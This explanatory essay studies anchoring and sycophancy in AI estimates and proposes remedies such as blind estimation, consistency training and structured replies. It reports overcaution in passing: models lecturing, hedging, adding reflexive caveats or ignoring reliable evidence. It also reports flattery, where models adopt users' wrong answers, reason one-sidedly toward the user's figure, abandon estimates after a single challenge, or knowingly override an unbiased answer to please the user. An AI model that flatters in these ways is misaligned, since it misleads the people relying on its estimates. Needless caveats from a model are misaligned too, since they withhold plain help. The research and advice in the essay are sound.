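Reasoning takes time and tokens, and there is conflicting evidence on whether it reduces anchoring. The two reasoning models in SynAnchors had the smallest share of anchored questions, but they were also among the most capable models in the test, so their results don't show what the reasoning contributed.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared reasoning models with closely related models that answered directly. It tested seven models from four families on 30 management scenarios covering six biases. Five of the scenarios tested anchoring. Models chose from a numbered scale, and the score was the shift in the average choice as a share of the scale's length. Anchors shifted choices by 0.163 on average, or about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all six biases, the reasoning models' shifts were 0.031 larger than those of the direct-answer models,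 a difference indistinguishable from zero. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the shifts, either overall or in the anchoring scenarios alone.

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. The models in Kraishan's experiment often reasoned only briefly. The limit went up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 whenever reasoning was on, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. Five anchoring scenarios are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The type of question may matter most. A model asked how many fjords Norway has can recall facts about the country's coast, whereas a management scenario may give it little to base an estimate on except the anchor.

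Reasoning probably helps when it brings in other information about the answer. Huang and colleagues provide a partial test because they applied several measures to the same two small models. The table shows the percentage of all SynAnchors questions that counted as anchored.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 36.8 | 43.0 |
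| Supply background facts | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| Ask the model to improve its answer | 38.4 | 48.0 |
| Have the model set standards for its answer first | 24.7 | 40.8 |
| Fine-tune the model on its own unbiased conversations | 33.3 | 37.0 |

Setting standards first is the measure closest to structured reasoning. It lowered the index on higher-or-lower questions from 0.39 to 0.31 in Llama and from 0.46 to 0.34 in Qwen. But on questions with unrelated numbers, the share that counted as anchored rose in both models. That rise may not be real anchoring, because the relative error used for those questions counts any change from the baseline answer. If the baseline answers came from the ordinary prompt, a measure that changed answers for reasons unrelated to the number would appear to increase anchoring. The same problem could explain the poor result for background facts.

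Kraishan also tried having models restate every number in the prompt before answering. The average shift fell by 0.015, about a tenth of the 0.16 anchoring effect. It fell in all five scenarios and in five of the seven models, but the result is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The instruction is easy to add, so it may be worth testing, though a reduction of this size would leave most of the anchoring effect in place.

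### Reasoning can hide what remains

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that reasoning made most models less likely to adopt a wrong answer suggested by the user. The next table shows how often each model switched to the user's answer, as a percentage of the questions it had answered correctly without the suggestion.

| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
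|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32 | 24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 14 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 5 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 17 |

All of these models are old, and the experiment used suggested answers rather than estimates. Its more lasting lesson is how the models reasoned when they still gave the user's answer. In the three small open models, the reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and then switched to the user's at the end. Less often, it contained a calculation error or an invented fact. On questions with no correct answer, it usually listed only the advantages of the user's choice.

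When reasoning led a model away from the user's suggested answer, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion. So when the text doesn't mention a suggestion, readers can't tell whether the suggestion had any effect.

The main worry in an appraisal is that the model will choose one-sided evidence. A model that has read "I'm hoping to get $14,000" could compare the user's car with five others that sold for high prices. Each comparison might be accurate, so a reader would find no mistake. A better check than reading the reasoning is to rerun the request with a hoped-for figure of $7,000 and see whether the model picks cheaper cars.

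### Estimating without the number

Blind estimation means asking for the estimate in a conversation that doesn't contain the number. The pull is then zero by construction, whatever the model's training or size. A company can automate it in five steps:

1. A program, or a separate call to a model, identifies the numbers in the request and the role of each.
2. It removes wishes, limits, irrelevant numbers and other people's estimates, but keeps the facts about the car or the job.
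3. The model answers the shortened request in several new conversations, and the program takes the median.
4. The program combines this median with any evidence from the original request, using the weighting formula.
5. The model writes the reply around the finished estimate, which it may not change.

In this invented example, a seller writes, "I'm hoping to get $14,000. My neighbor sold a similar car for $11,000." The shortened request contains only the make, year, mileage and state of the bodywork. Five runs give $9,200, $9,400, $9,500, $9,800 and $10,100, so the blind estimate is the median, $9,500.

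The neighbor's $11,000 sale is evidence of what this car is worth. Suppose the model's past appraisals have a typical error of $1,000, and a single sale of a similar car predicts this car's price with a typical error of $2,000. If the errors are independent, the sale gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the estimate moves from $9,500 to 0.8 × $9,500 + 0.2 × $11,000 = $9,800, with a typical error of about $900.

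The program compares the estimate with the seller's hoped-for price only after the estimate is made. The seller's $14,000 is $4,200 above the $9,800 estimate, more than four times the typical error, so the reply should treat that price as unlikely. The estimate would be the same if the seller had hoped for $7,000 or $28,000.

This takes about seven model calls instead of one, although the five estimates can run at the same time. An individual user can do a simpler version by starting a new chat, with memory of earlier chats turned off, and leaving the figure out of the first message.

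The order of the steps matters because a model that estimates first and then sees the user's figure may abandon its estimate. In the T-shirt experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so after a single challenge in almost every conversation where the suggested price was plausible. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation* (2026) reports that models can't predict what they would have said without a piece of information, but can find out by sending a prompt that omits it to a fresh copy of themselves. Even then, they sometimes knowingly overrode the copy's answer in favor of the user. The study covered race, gender and sycophancy rather than numerical estimates, but the finding is a good reason to let a program do the arithmetic in step 4.

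Choosing which text to remove can be difficult. If the program deletes the number but leaves "I know that's ambitious," the model can infer that the seller wants a high price. If it deletes the whole sentence "I hope to pay $40,000 because my brother will do the plumbing," it loses a fact that should lower the estimate. The automated graders tested by Kapetanovic and colleagues reacted mostly to the grading history as a whole, so a company that wants an independent second grade should remove all of it, not just the earlier score.

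### Components, repeated runs and opposing numbers

Some methods make an estimate steadier or easier to check without removing the number. One is to build the estimate from parts, such as cabinets, counters, appliances and labor. A person can compare each part with a price list, which is harder to do with a single total. The parts still need blind estimates to be independent of the number, because a model that knows the homeowner hopes to pay $40,000 may price every part 10 percent too low, which would make the total 10 percent too low.

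The evidence for splitting an estimate into components comes from probability problems that Bayes' rule can solve, which Jhang gave models in a later stage of the experiments on random and reliable sources. Breaking the calculation into short steps brought the error close to the lowest possible level. Asking for several candidate answers with weights produced an average error 2.75 percentage points higher than asking for them without weights. A kitchen estimate has no such formula, so the benefit may be smaller there.

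A model can start from a base rate, such as the usual price of a kitchen of that size, and adjust that instead of the user's figure. But the base rate must come from a price guide or a request that omits the user's figure, because a model that has already seen the $40,000 can bias its estimate of the usual price toward it.

Averaging several runs reduces random variation but not anchoring. If the $14,000 raises every appraisal by about $1,800, the average of a hundred appraisals will still be about $1,800 too high. Asking for five estimates in one reply did not reliably change anchoring in Jhang's experiment. The half-or-double test is more useful because it reveals the anchor's effect.

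Lou and Sun also tried showing GPT-4 the high and low predictions together. This worked well on the eight of twelve questions where the model's baseline answer lay between the two predictions. On one of these, the baseline was 68, and the model averaged 60.9 after the low prediction, 75.7 after the high one and 68.5 after both. The method failed on the other four questions. In the clearest case, the baseline was 234,700. The model averaged about 381,500 and 522,600 when shown the predictions separately, and 453,500, roughly halfway between, when shown both.

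GPT-4 seems to have averaged the predictions rather than resisted them. Choosing a low number to balance a user's $14,000 requires a blind estimate, made without reference to the user's figure, and once you have that estimate the low number is unnecessary. Showing both figures is more useful when both are real evidence, such as two independent quotes.

### Training

Training costs the most at the start but adds nothing to the cost of each answer. In consistency training, developers write pairs of requests that differ only in a number that shouldn't matter, and penalize the model for answering them differently. For estimates, the penalty could be

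[ln(estimate with the number) − ln(estimate without it)]².

A simpler version trains the model to give the same answer when the request includes the number as it gave when the number was left out.

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, did something similar for claims. They added a false belief to questions from public collections, collected good replies to the original questions, and trained two small Gemma models to give those replies even when the false belief was present. To limit side effects, they changed only about 3 percent of the units in the models' feed-forward networks. In the smaller model, the rate of siding with users' views on language research fell from 91 to 50 percent, where 50 is neutral, but the rate for political views rose from 50 to 80 percent. A score of 50 also doesn't prove good judgment, since a model that always chose the first option could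 get it too.

There is less evidence on numbers, and it is less encouraging. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on their own unbiased conversations, the share of held-out questions that showed anchoring fell by only 1.4 and 3 percentage points. The fine-tuning was small, so more varied training might do better.

The other approach rewards accuracy whatever the user hopes for. Developers could take cars with known sale prices, add a randomly chosen hope to each request, and reward estimates close to the sale price. Let *e* be the error of the model's baseline estimate, *d* the distance from that estimate to the hope, and *w* the share of the distance that the model moves. Its new error is e + w × d. If *d* is random and unrelated to *e*, then

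average squared error = average of e² + w² × average of d².

Any movement toward the number the user hopes for adds to the error, so training favors a *w* of zero. If the baseline error is $1,000 and the hoped-for number is typically $4,000 away, a *w* of 0.2 would raise the typical error to about $1,280.

The hoped-for prices have to be random because real sellers of expensive cars tend to hope for more. A model trained on real requests could learn to use the seller's hope as a clue to the price, and might then fail the half-or-double test. The calculation shows what such a reward would favor, but not how well training would work in practice or whether the habit would carry over from questions about cars to questions about kitchens.

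### Ignoring too much

A model can satisfy either kind of training by ignoring every number that users mention. Suppose it estimates a contractor's bill at $64,000, with a typical error of $5,000, and the contractor has given a fixed-price quote of $78,000 that is usually right to within $1,000. Giving the quote a weight of 0.96 brings the estimate to about $77,500 and the typical error below $1,000. A model that ignores the quote still has a typical error of $5,000. Training data should therefore include numbers that are evidence as well as numbers that only express users' hopes, with the correctly weighted estimate as the target.

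Jhang's measure of "source selectivity" can detect this kind of overcorrection:

selectivity = index for a reliable source − index for a random number

Selectivity was about 0.46 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and −0.02 for Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning effort. With low effort, Gemini's selectivity was 0.18. The additional reasoning barely changed the small effect of random numbers on Gemini's estimates, but it removed nearly all the effect of figures from the reliable source. Disregarding that source did no harm here because Jhang's figures were wrong, but it would be a mistake with an accurate quote for a kitchen the model knows little about.

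Testers should measure both indices before and after they introduce an instruction, a procedure or new training, using questions the model can't answer from memory. The index for random numbers should fall toward zero, while the index for reliable figures should stay near the weight their reliability justifies. If both fall to zero, the model has begun to ignore useful evidence as well as random numbers.

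Blind estimation can also fail when the removed number was the only information. Blind answers about an invented river, for example, are likely to vary widely. When they do, a program can ask the user for more details or say that the model has no basis for an estimate.

### Which measure suits which number

| Role of the number | How to make the estimate | What to do with the number afterward |
|---|---|---|
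| Evidence | Estimate blind, then combine the two figures | Give it the weight its accuracy deserves |
| Limit | Estimate blind | Use it to plan the work |
| Wish | Estimate blind | Compare it with the finished estimate |
| Noise | Delete the number before asking | Nothing |
| Unclear | Estimate blind, then work out each reading | Ask the user if the readings lead to different decisions |

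## Writing the reply when the hoped-for figure is unrealistic

A good estimate doesn't help the car seller if the reply still makes $14,000 sound possible. Once a model has estimated $9,500, it has to give the seller that number, explain it and help with the sale. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance relevant to this.

### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document describing how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values, listed in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

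When a user hopes for an unrealistic figure, honesty can seem to conflict with respect for their choices. In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" lets people down where its abilities would help most, and that one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to raise consequences the user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to them.

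Users can still ask for a one-sided answer. But Newsroom America reports in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) that the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. The model therefore shouldn't treat "I'm hoping to get $14,000" as a request for an optimistic appraisal.

The previous edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is more specific and rules out even white lies. The facts in a reply "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased," which is the principle behind the half-or-double test. For uncertain quantities, the model should use round numbers and, where appropriate, ranges. If a conversation seems to be heading away from the user's long-term goals, the model should "briefly and respectfully" mention it and then respect the user's decision. Mowshowitz compared the two editions and found them similar in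 philosophy and practice, so this advice is probably still a fair guide.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and others. An online summary with the same title says Claude should avoid "epistemic cowardice", which usually means giving a vague answer to escape controversy or spare someone disappointment. The summary also quotes Anthropic's view that the risks of an unhelpful or overcautious Claude are "just as real to us" as those of a harmful or dishonest one. By that standard, refusing to name a price would also fail the seller.

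Models don't fully meet the aims these documents describe. In OpenAI's tests, compliance with the whole Model Spec was 72 percent for GPT-4o and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### The order of the reply

A reply to someone with an unrealistic figure works best in this order:

1. Give the estimate and its range.
2. Say plainly that the hoped-for figure is outside the range.
3. Show the calculation.
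4. Say what would have to be true for the figure to hold.
5. Offer the best route toward what the user wants.

For the car, with invented details, the result might be:

> Your car should sell for about $9,500, most likely between $8,000 and $11,000. I don't expect anyone to pay $14,000. Similar cars sell for about $10,800, but yours has 30,000 more miles than most of them, which lowers the price by about $1,300. A price of $14,000 would be realistic for the same model three years newer. Selling privately rather than to a dealer should get you the best price, and I can write the advertisement.

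The reply gives the estimate first because some people read only the first two lines. Ideally, the model has already made that estimate without access to the seller's figure.

The second sentence is useful even though $14,000 is obviously higher than $11,000. A hopeful seller can read a range as only the ordinary outcomes and assume that a lucky sale might go higher.

Showing the calculation lets the seller correct mistakes, such as a wrong mileage, that they couldn't spot from the total alone. Stating the conditions for reaching the hoped-for figure lets them supply facts the model doesn't have, such as that their car is the newer version. The model should also say how hard those conditions are to meet, because "you could get $14,000 with the right buyer" states a condition but sounds like encouragement.

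The last step depends on what the seller needs the $14,000 for. If it is for the deposit on a van, looking for a cheaper van might help more than improving the advertisement.

### Revenue that grows 40 percent a month

A founder writes that their software subscriptions bring in $10,000 a month, up from $6,000 six months ago. They hope to grow 40 percent a month and ask what revenue will be in three years. The growth rate looks merely ambitious until someone compounds it:

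$10,000 × 1.4³⁶ ≈ $1.8 billion a month

A poor reply might read: "With strong execution, you could reach $1.8 billion a month! To be more conservative, plan for 25 percent growth, which would still give you about $31 million." The arithmetic is correct, but the "conservative" rate is just a discount on the founder's hope. A better reply starts from the company's record:

> I expect about $80,000 a month in three years, and anything from $30,000 to $220,000 is plausible. Growth of 40 percent a month won't last that long, because it would take your revenue to $1.8 billion a month. At $20 per subscriber, you would need 91 million subscribers, and you have 500. Your revenue has grown about 9 percent a month recently. Growth usually slows as companies get bigger, so I assumed an average of 6 percent. A short burst of 40 percent is possible, and six months of it would take you to $75,000. If you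 tell me how many people try the product and how many cancel each month, I can work out which of the two is holding you back more.

The range is wide because small differences in a monthly rate compound too. Its ends correspond to average growth of 3 and 9 percent.

### Turning $50,000 into $1 million

An investor has $50,000 and wants $1 million in ten years without adding any money. The required return is

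(1,000,000 / 50,000)^(1/10) − 1 = 20^0.1 − 1 ≈ 35 percent a year.

The most likely bad reply here is a cautious one: "All investments carry risk, and past performance is no guarantee of future results. Consider speaking to a financial adviser. That said, with discipline and a long-term approach, your goal could be within reach." The investor learns nothing from such general warnings, and the only specific claim, that the goal could be within reach, is false.

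> Your $50,000 would probably grow to about $100,000 over ten years in a broad stock fund, assuming a return of 7 percent a year, but anything from $50,000 to $200,000 wouldn't surprise me. I wouldn't plan on $1 million, which would take 35 percent a year. Investments that could return that much could also lose most of your money. If you can add $1,000 a month, you would have about $270,000 after ten years and $1 million after about 24. Reaching $1 million in ten years would take about $5,300 a month.

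These figures leave out taxes and fees. The investor may reasonably think 7 percent is too low, since US stocks have returned about 10 percent a year over the long run before inflation. A 10 percent return would give about $130,000. Even 15 percent a year would give only about $200,000, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which rate the model picked. In such cases, the model can say so and avoid an argument about assumptions.

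### Losing 15 kg in a month

Someone wants to lose 15 kg before a wedding in 30 days. The usual rule of thumb goes back to a 1958 calculation by the physician Max Wishnofsky, who equated a pound of lost weight with 3,500 kcal, or about 7,700 kcal per kilogram. The daily deficit is then

15 × 7,700 / 30 = 3,850 kcal.

Most adults burn between 2,000 and 3,000 kcal a day, so eating nothing at all wouldn't be enough.

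The rule is approximate. People often lose water in the first week or two of a diet, so their weight can drop faster than the rule predicts. Over many months the rule overestimates weight loss, because a lighter body burns less energy. Neither error is large enough to make losing 15 kg in a month realistic. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends losing about 1 to 2 pounds a week, which is roughly 2 to 4 kg in a month and corresponds to a daily deficit of about 500 to 1,000 kcal.

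Compromising on a figure in between is dangerous here. If a model replies, "Fifteen is ambitious, so let's aim for ten," the user still needs a deficit of nearly 2,600 kcal a day, and the model will have to suggest a starvation diet to meet the target. Britain's National Health Service advises people to follow diets of 800 kcal a day or less only under medical supervision.

> You can expect to lose about 2 to 4 kg by the wedding, perhaps a little more on the scale because of water. You can't safely lose 15 kg in that time. You would have to burn about 3,900 kcal a day more than you eat, and most people don't burn that much in total, so I'd advise against trying to get there by fasting. At a safe pace, 15 kg takes three and a half to seven months. For the wedding, I'd choose clothes that fit you now. If you tell me your height, weight and any medical conditions, I can help you work out whether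 15 kg is a sensible goal and plan the first month.

Here the model should give the arithmetic but not list what would have to be true, since a list of ways to lose weight that fast could serve as instructions. It also needs the person's height and weight before it helps with the slower plan, because losing 15 kg would be harmful at any speed for someone who weighs 55 kg.

### When the user hasn't asked for an estimate

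The founder might write, "Build me a three-year revenue spreadsheet with 40 percent monthly growth." The model should build it with that rate. But models tend to go along with a user's premise more readily in a task than in a question, as Botas and colleagues found for claims. A spreadsheet delivered without comment would leave the founder with a forecast of $1.8 billion a month. OpenAI's 2025 guidance treats withholding something that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie of omission.

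The model can address an unrealistic growth rate in one sentence, such as "At 40 percent, revenue reaches $1.8 billion a month by the end, so I've put the growth rate in its own cell and added a second column at 6 percent." If the spreadsheet is for investors, the model should also label the 40 percent as an assumption in the file, because the investors won't see the conversation.

The same applies to assumptions the model retrieves from earlier chats. In the financial tests by Zhao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged the influence of a user's preferences in 21 percent of its Finance Agent answers when the preferences were in the prompt, but in none when it retrieved them with a memory tool. A user who has forgotten telling the model about a hoped-for growth rate is unlikely to notice its effect unless the reply mentions it.

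Sometimes the unrealistic figure is a negotiating position. A seller who writes "I'm going to ask for $14,000, so write the advertisement" may know that the car will sell for less. The model can write the advertisement at that price, as long as it doesn't add false claims such as "priced below market value." It should tell the seller that it expects the car to sell for about $9,500, and that asking 47 percent more may deter buyers from making an offer. It can then suggest a high but defensible opening price, perhaps $10,900, and help the seller decide on the lowest offer they would accept.

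### When the figure is unlikely but possible

Suppose the seller hopes for $11,000. If the model's typical error is $1,000 and its errors follow a bell curve, the car has about a 7 percent chance of being worth that much, so "unrealistic" would be too strong. The reply could say that $11,000 is possible, with about a one in fifteen chance, and suggest listing the car at that price for two weeks before lowering it. Whether that is a good plan depends on how soon the seller needs the money.

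OpenAI's 2025 default was to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user asked for them. That suits most conversations, but a rough probability helps a seller decide how long to hold out.

### When the user pushes back

When a user pushes back, the model should change its estimate only for a reason, meaning anything that would have changed the estimate if the user had included it in the original request without mentioning their hope. For a car, that could be a new engine with receipts, a mistake in the calculation, or a list of recent sales the model didn't know about. "I really think it's worth more," "Are you sure?" and "You're being negative" are not reasons, because they add no information about the car.

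When a user objects to an estimate, the model should recheck its work once, since the user may have a good reason they haven't explained. If the estimate doesn't change, the reply can say so briefly and name what would change it: "I still get $9,500. If it has had major work done or is a higher trim level, tell me and I'll redo the estimate." If the seller then mentions the engine, the model should give the new number and the reason for it: "That adds about $800, so I now expect $10,300."

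Small concessions are harder to spot than the complete reversals that Claude Haiku 4.5 made in the T-shirt experiment, because each one looks like politeness. Suppose a model moves 10 percent of the remaining distance toward $14,000 each time the seller objects. After five objections it has moved 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent of the way, and its estimate is about $11,300. To prevent this, the model should compare each revision with its first estimate and check that it can give a reason for the whole difference.

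A model can keep its estimate without persuading the user to accept it. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model replies that this contradicts the scientific consensus but that it isn't there to persuade them. OpenAI comments that the model "stands its ground without pushing further." Likewise, the car seller can still list the car at $14,000 and see whether it sells.

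### Common failures and how to spot them

| Failure | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the difference | "About $11,750" | The estimate rises when the seller hopes for more |
| Stretching the range | "Between $8,000 and $14,000" | One end of the range follows the hoped-for figure |
| Burying the estimate | Two paragraphs on the car's strong points, then $9,500 | A reader who stops after three sentences doesn't know the price |
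| Lecturing | A page about realistic expectations | Warnings take up more space than the estimate and the advice, or return after the seller has acknowledged them |
| Excessive pessimism | "You'd be lucky to get $7,000" | The estimate falls when the seller hopes for more, or is lower than it would be with no hope mentioned |

The half-or-double test can reveal a split difference, a stretched range and some cases of excessive pessimism. Burying the estimate or lecturing the user doesn't change the numbers, so testers have to check the text for these faults, for example by counting the words before the estimate.

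Developers who train hard against sycophancy may get more pessimism and lecturing. Horn complained in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* (November 2026) that models from OpenAI and Anthropic add caveats or small disagreements even where the right answer is a plain yes or no. This is one user's impression, but it suggests that test sets should include realistic hopes, such as a seller's hope for $9,800 when that price is realistic and the model should say so. Otherwise, a model that always disagrees will get a perfect score.

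### Do models lean toward good news or bad?

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for a general lean in 16 models. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, projects, businesses, health and similar matters. Each model estimated the probability of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and separately the probability of not passing. The two should add up to 100 percent. The score, which they call skew, is

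skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

A model that gives a 60 percent chance of passing and a 50 percent chance of not passing has a skew of +10. Cho and Koshiyama call positive scores optimistic and negative ones pessimistic. Fourteen of the sixteen models scored between +4.2 and +16.6, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −7.7.

"Optimistic" is a misleading name for a positive score. The formula simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two probabilities doesn't change the score. A model that gives 60 percent for passing and 50 percent for failing scores +10, and so does a model that gives 50 and 60, although the second is more pessimistic. A model that greatly overrates success still scores zero if its answers add up to 100 percent, such as 90 and 10. Cho and Koshiyama also define separate scores for the two questions, which help distinguish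 these cases, but their ranking uses the combined score. A positive score means that the two probabilities add up to more than 100 percent, as they would if the model overrated whichever outcome it was asked about.

That still matters for hoped-for figures, because people usually ask about success. If the founder asks for the chance of reaching $220,000 a month, a model with a positive skew will tend to give a higher figure than the founder would get by asking for the chance of missing the target and subtracting it from 100 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would tend to give a lower one. A simple remedy is to ask both questions in separate conversations and scale the answers so that they add up to 100 percent. If the model gives 30 percent for reaching the target and 80 percent for missing it, the adjusted chance of success is 30/110, or about 27 percent.

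When a scenario stated the relevant rate, such as a 25 percent acceptance rate, the skew disappeared in every model, so it is worth looking up a real rate before estimating. Changing "a person" to "you" or "your friend" moved the estimates of the two models tested by less than 2 points, so sycophancy probably doesn't cause the skew. A warning about optimism lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by 3.6 points, about a third of its skew, but the same warning could worsen the estimates of a model that already leans low.

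Training can raise or lower the skew. Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with their chat versions. The chat version's skew was 6 to 16 points lower in all five Qwen pairs and 15 to 41 points higher in all four Llama pairs. A correction that works for one company's model may therefore harm another's. The scenarios all had reasonable probabilities between 20 and 80 percent, so the results don't show how models treat practically impossible figures.

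### How agreeable advice affects people

Several experiments suggest that people like agreeable advice and that it harms them. Batista and Griffiths summarize two from 2025. In one, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people rated its replies as better. In the other, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship, but trusted the model more and considered it less biased. If people react to advice about prices in the same way, the seller will prefer the agreeable model, even though its advice delays them by two months.

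The largest experiment on decisions suggests the opposite. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting the stock market and sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, and some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

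The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82 percent of 249 surveyed researchers had predicted that it would drive them apart. It also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than deciding alone did.

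Much of the conflict may come from differences in what the studies compared. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Cheng's experiment compared a sycophantic model with one designed to be the opposite, which doesn't show whether people would have been better off with no advice. They also note that Rathje's experiment found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, only from models explicitly told to flatter or disagree. An ordinary chatbot seems to slant its advice but still tell people things they hadn't considered.

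On tasks with a correct answer, people moved further from their first leaning when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer, stated more facts, or gave a larger share of opposing arguments. These are correlations, but they favor putting a plain estimate in the reply. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that flattery made criticism easier to accept, so praising the car first probably won't help the seller accept $9,500.

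People also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. This offers some reassurance to developers who worry that honest estimates will drive users away, though the experiment didn't include a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one. Participants also stated only a direction, not a figure, and someone who has been counting on $14,000 for months may take an honest estimate less well.

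Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that experienced users learn to discount a chatbot's agreement. In their data, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning. If users do discount agreement, agreeable models also make good news less useful. A seller whose hoped-for price is realistic learns little from a model that tells every seller the same thing.

### Objections from hope and autonomy

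The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham found that specific, difficult goals usually lead to better performance than easy or vague ones. A founder who hopes for 40 percent revenue growth may work harder than one who expects 6 percent, so an honest estimate could lower revenue.

This is a good argument for ambitious goals but not for inflated estimates. The founder can aim for 15 percent a month and still plan hiring around 6 percent. Locke and Latham also found that harder goals stop improving performance once people reach the limits of their ability. Someone who aims to lose 15 kg and has lost 3 kg after a month has done well, but may feel like a failure and give up.

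The objection shows that a single estimate can mislead when the outcome depends on effort, so the model should say what its estimate assumes and how much the user could change it. "About $80,000 a month at your current pace, and perhaps twice that if you halve the number of customers who cancel" gives the founder something to work on. A seller's hope and determination have much less effect on the price of a car, because buyers are paying for the car itself.

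Users also have the right to choose goals that a model considers unwise. An investor may prefer a small chance of $1 million to a near certainty of $100,000, and a model can't prove them wrong by calculation. But they can only make that choice if they know the chance is small, so a model supports their autonomy by telling them clearly, once. Repeating it in every reply treats them as if they hadn't understood, and refusing to help replaces their decision with the model's.

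The hardest case is a user who doesn't want to hear the estimate. If the founder writes, "I know 40 percent is a long shot. Skip the odds and help me plan the launch," the model should skip the odds, because the founder has already acknowledged that 40 percent is unlikely. But the model should give the estimate if the plan depends on the unrealistic figure. For example, if the founder later asks for help with a five-year office lease that they could afford only if the 40 percent forecast came true, the model should mention the $80,000 estimate before it drafts anything.
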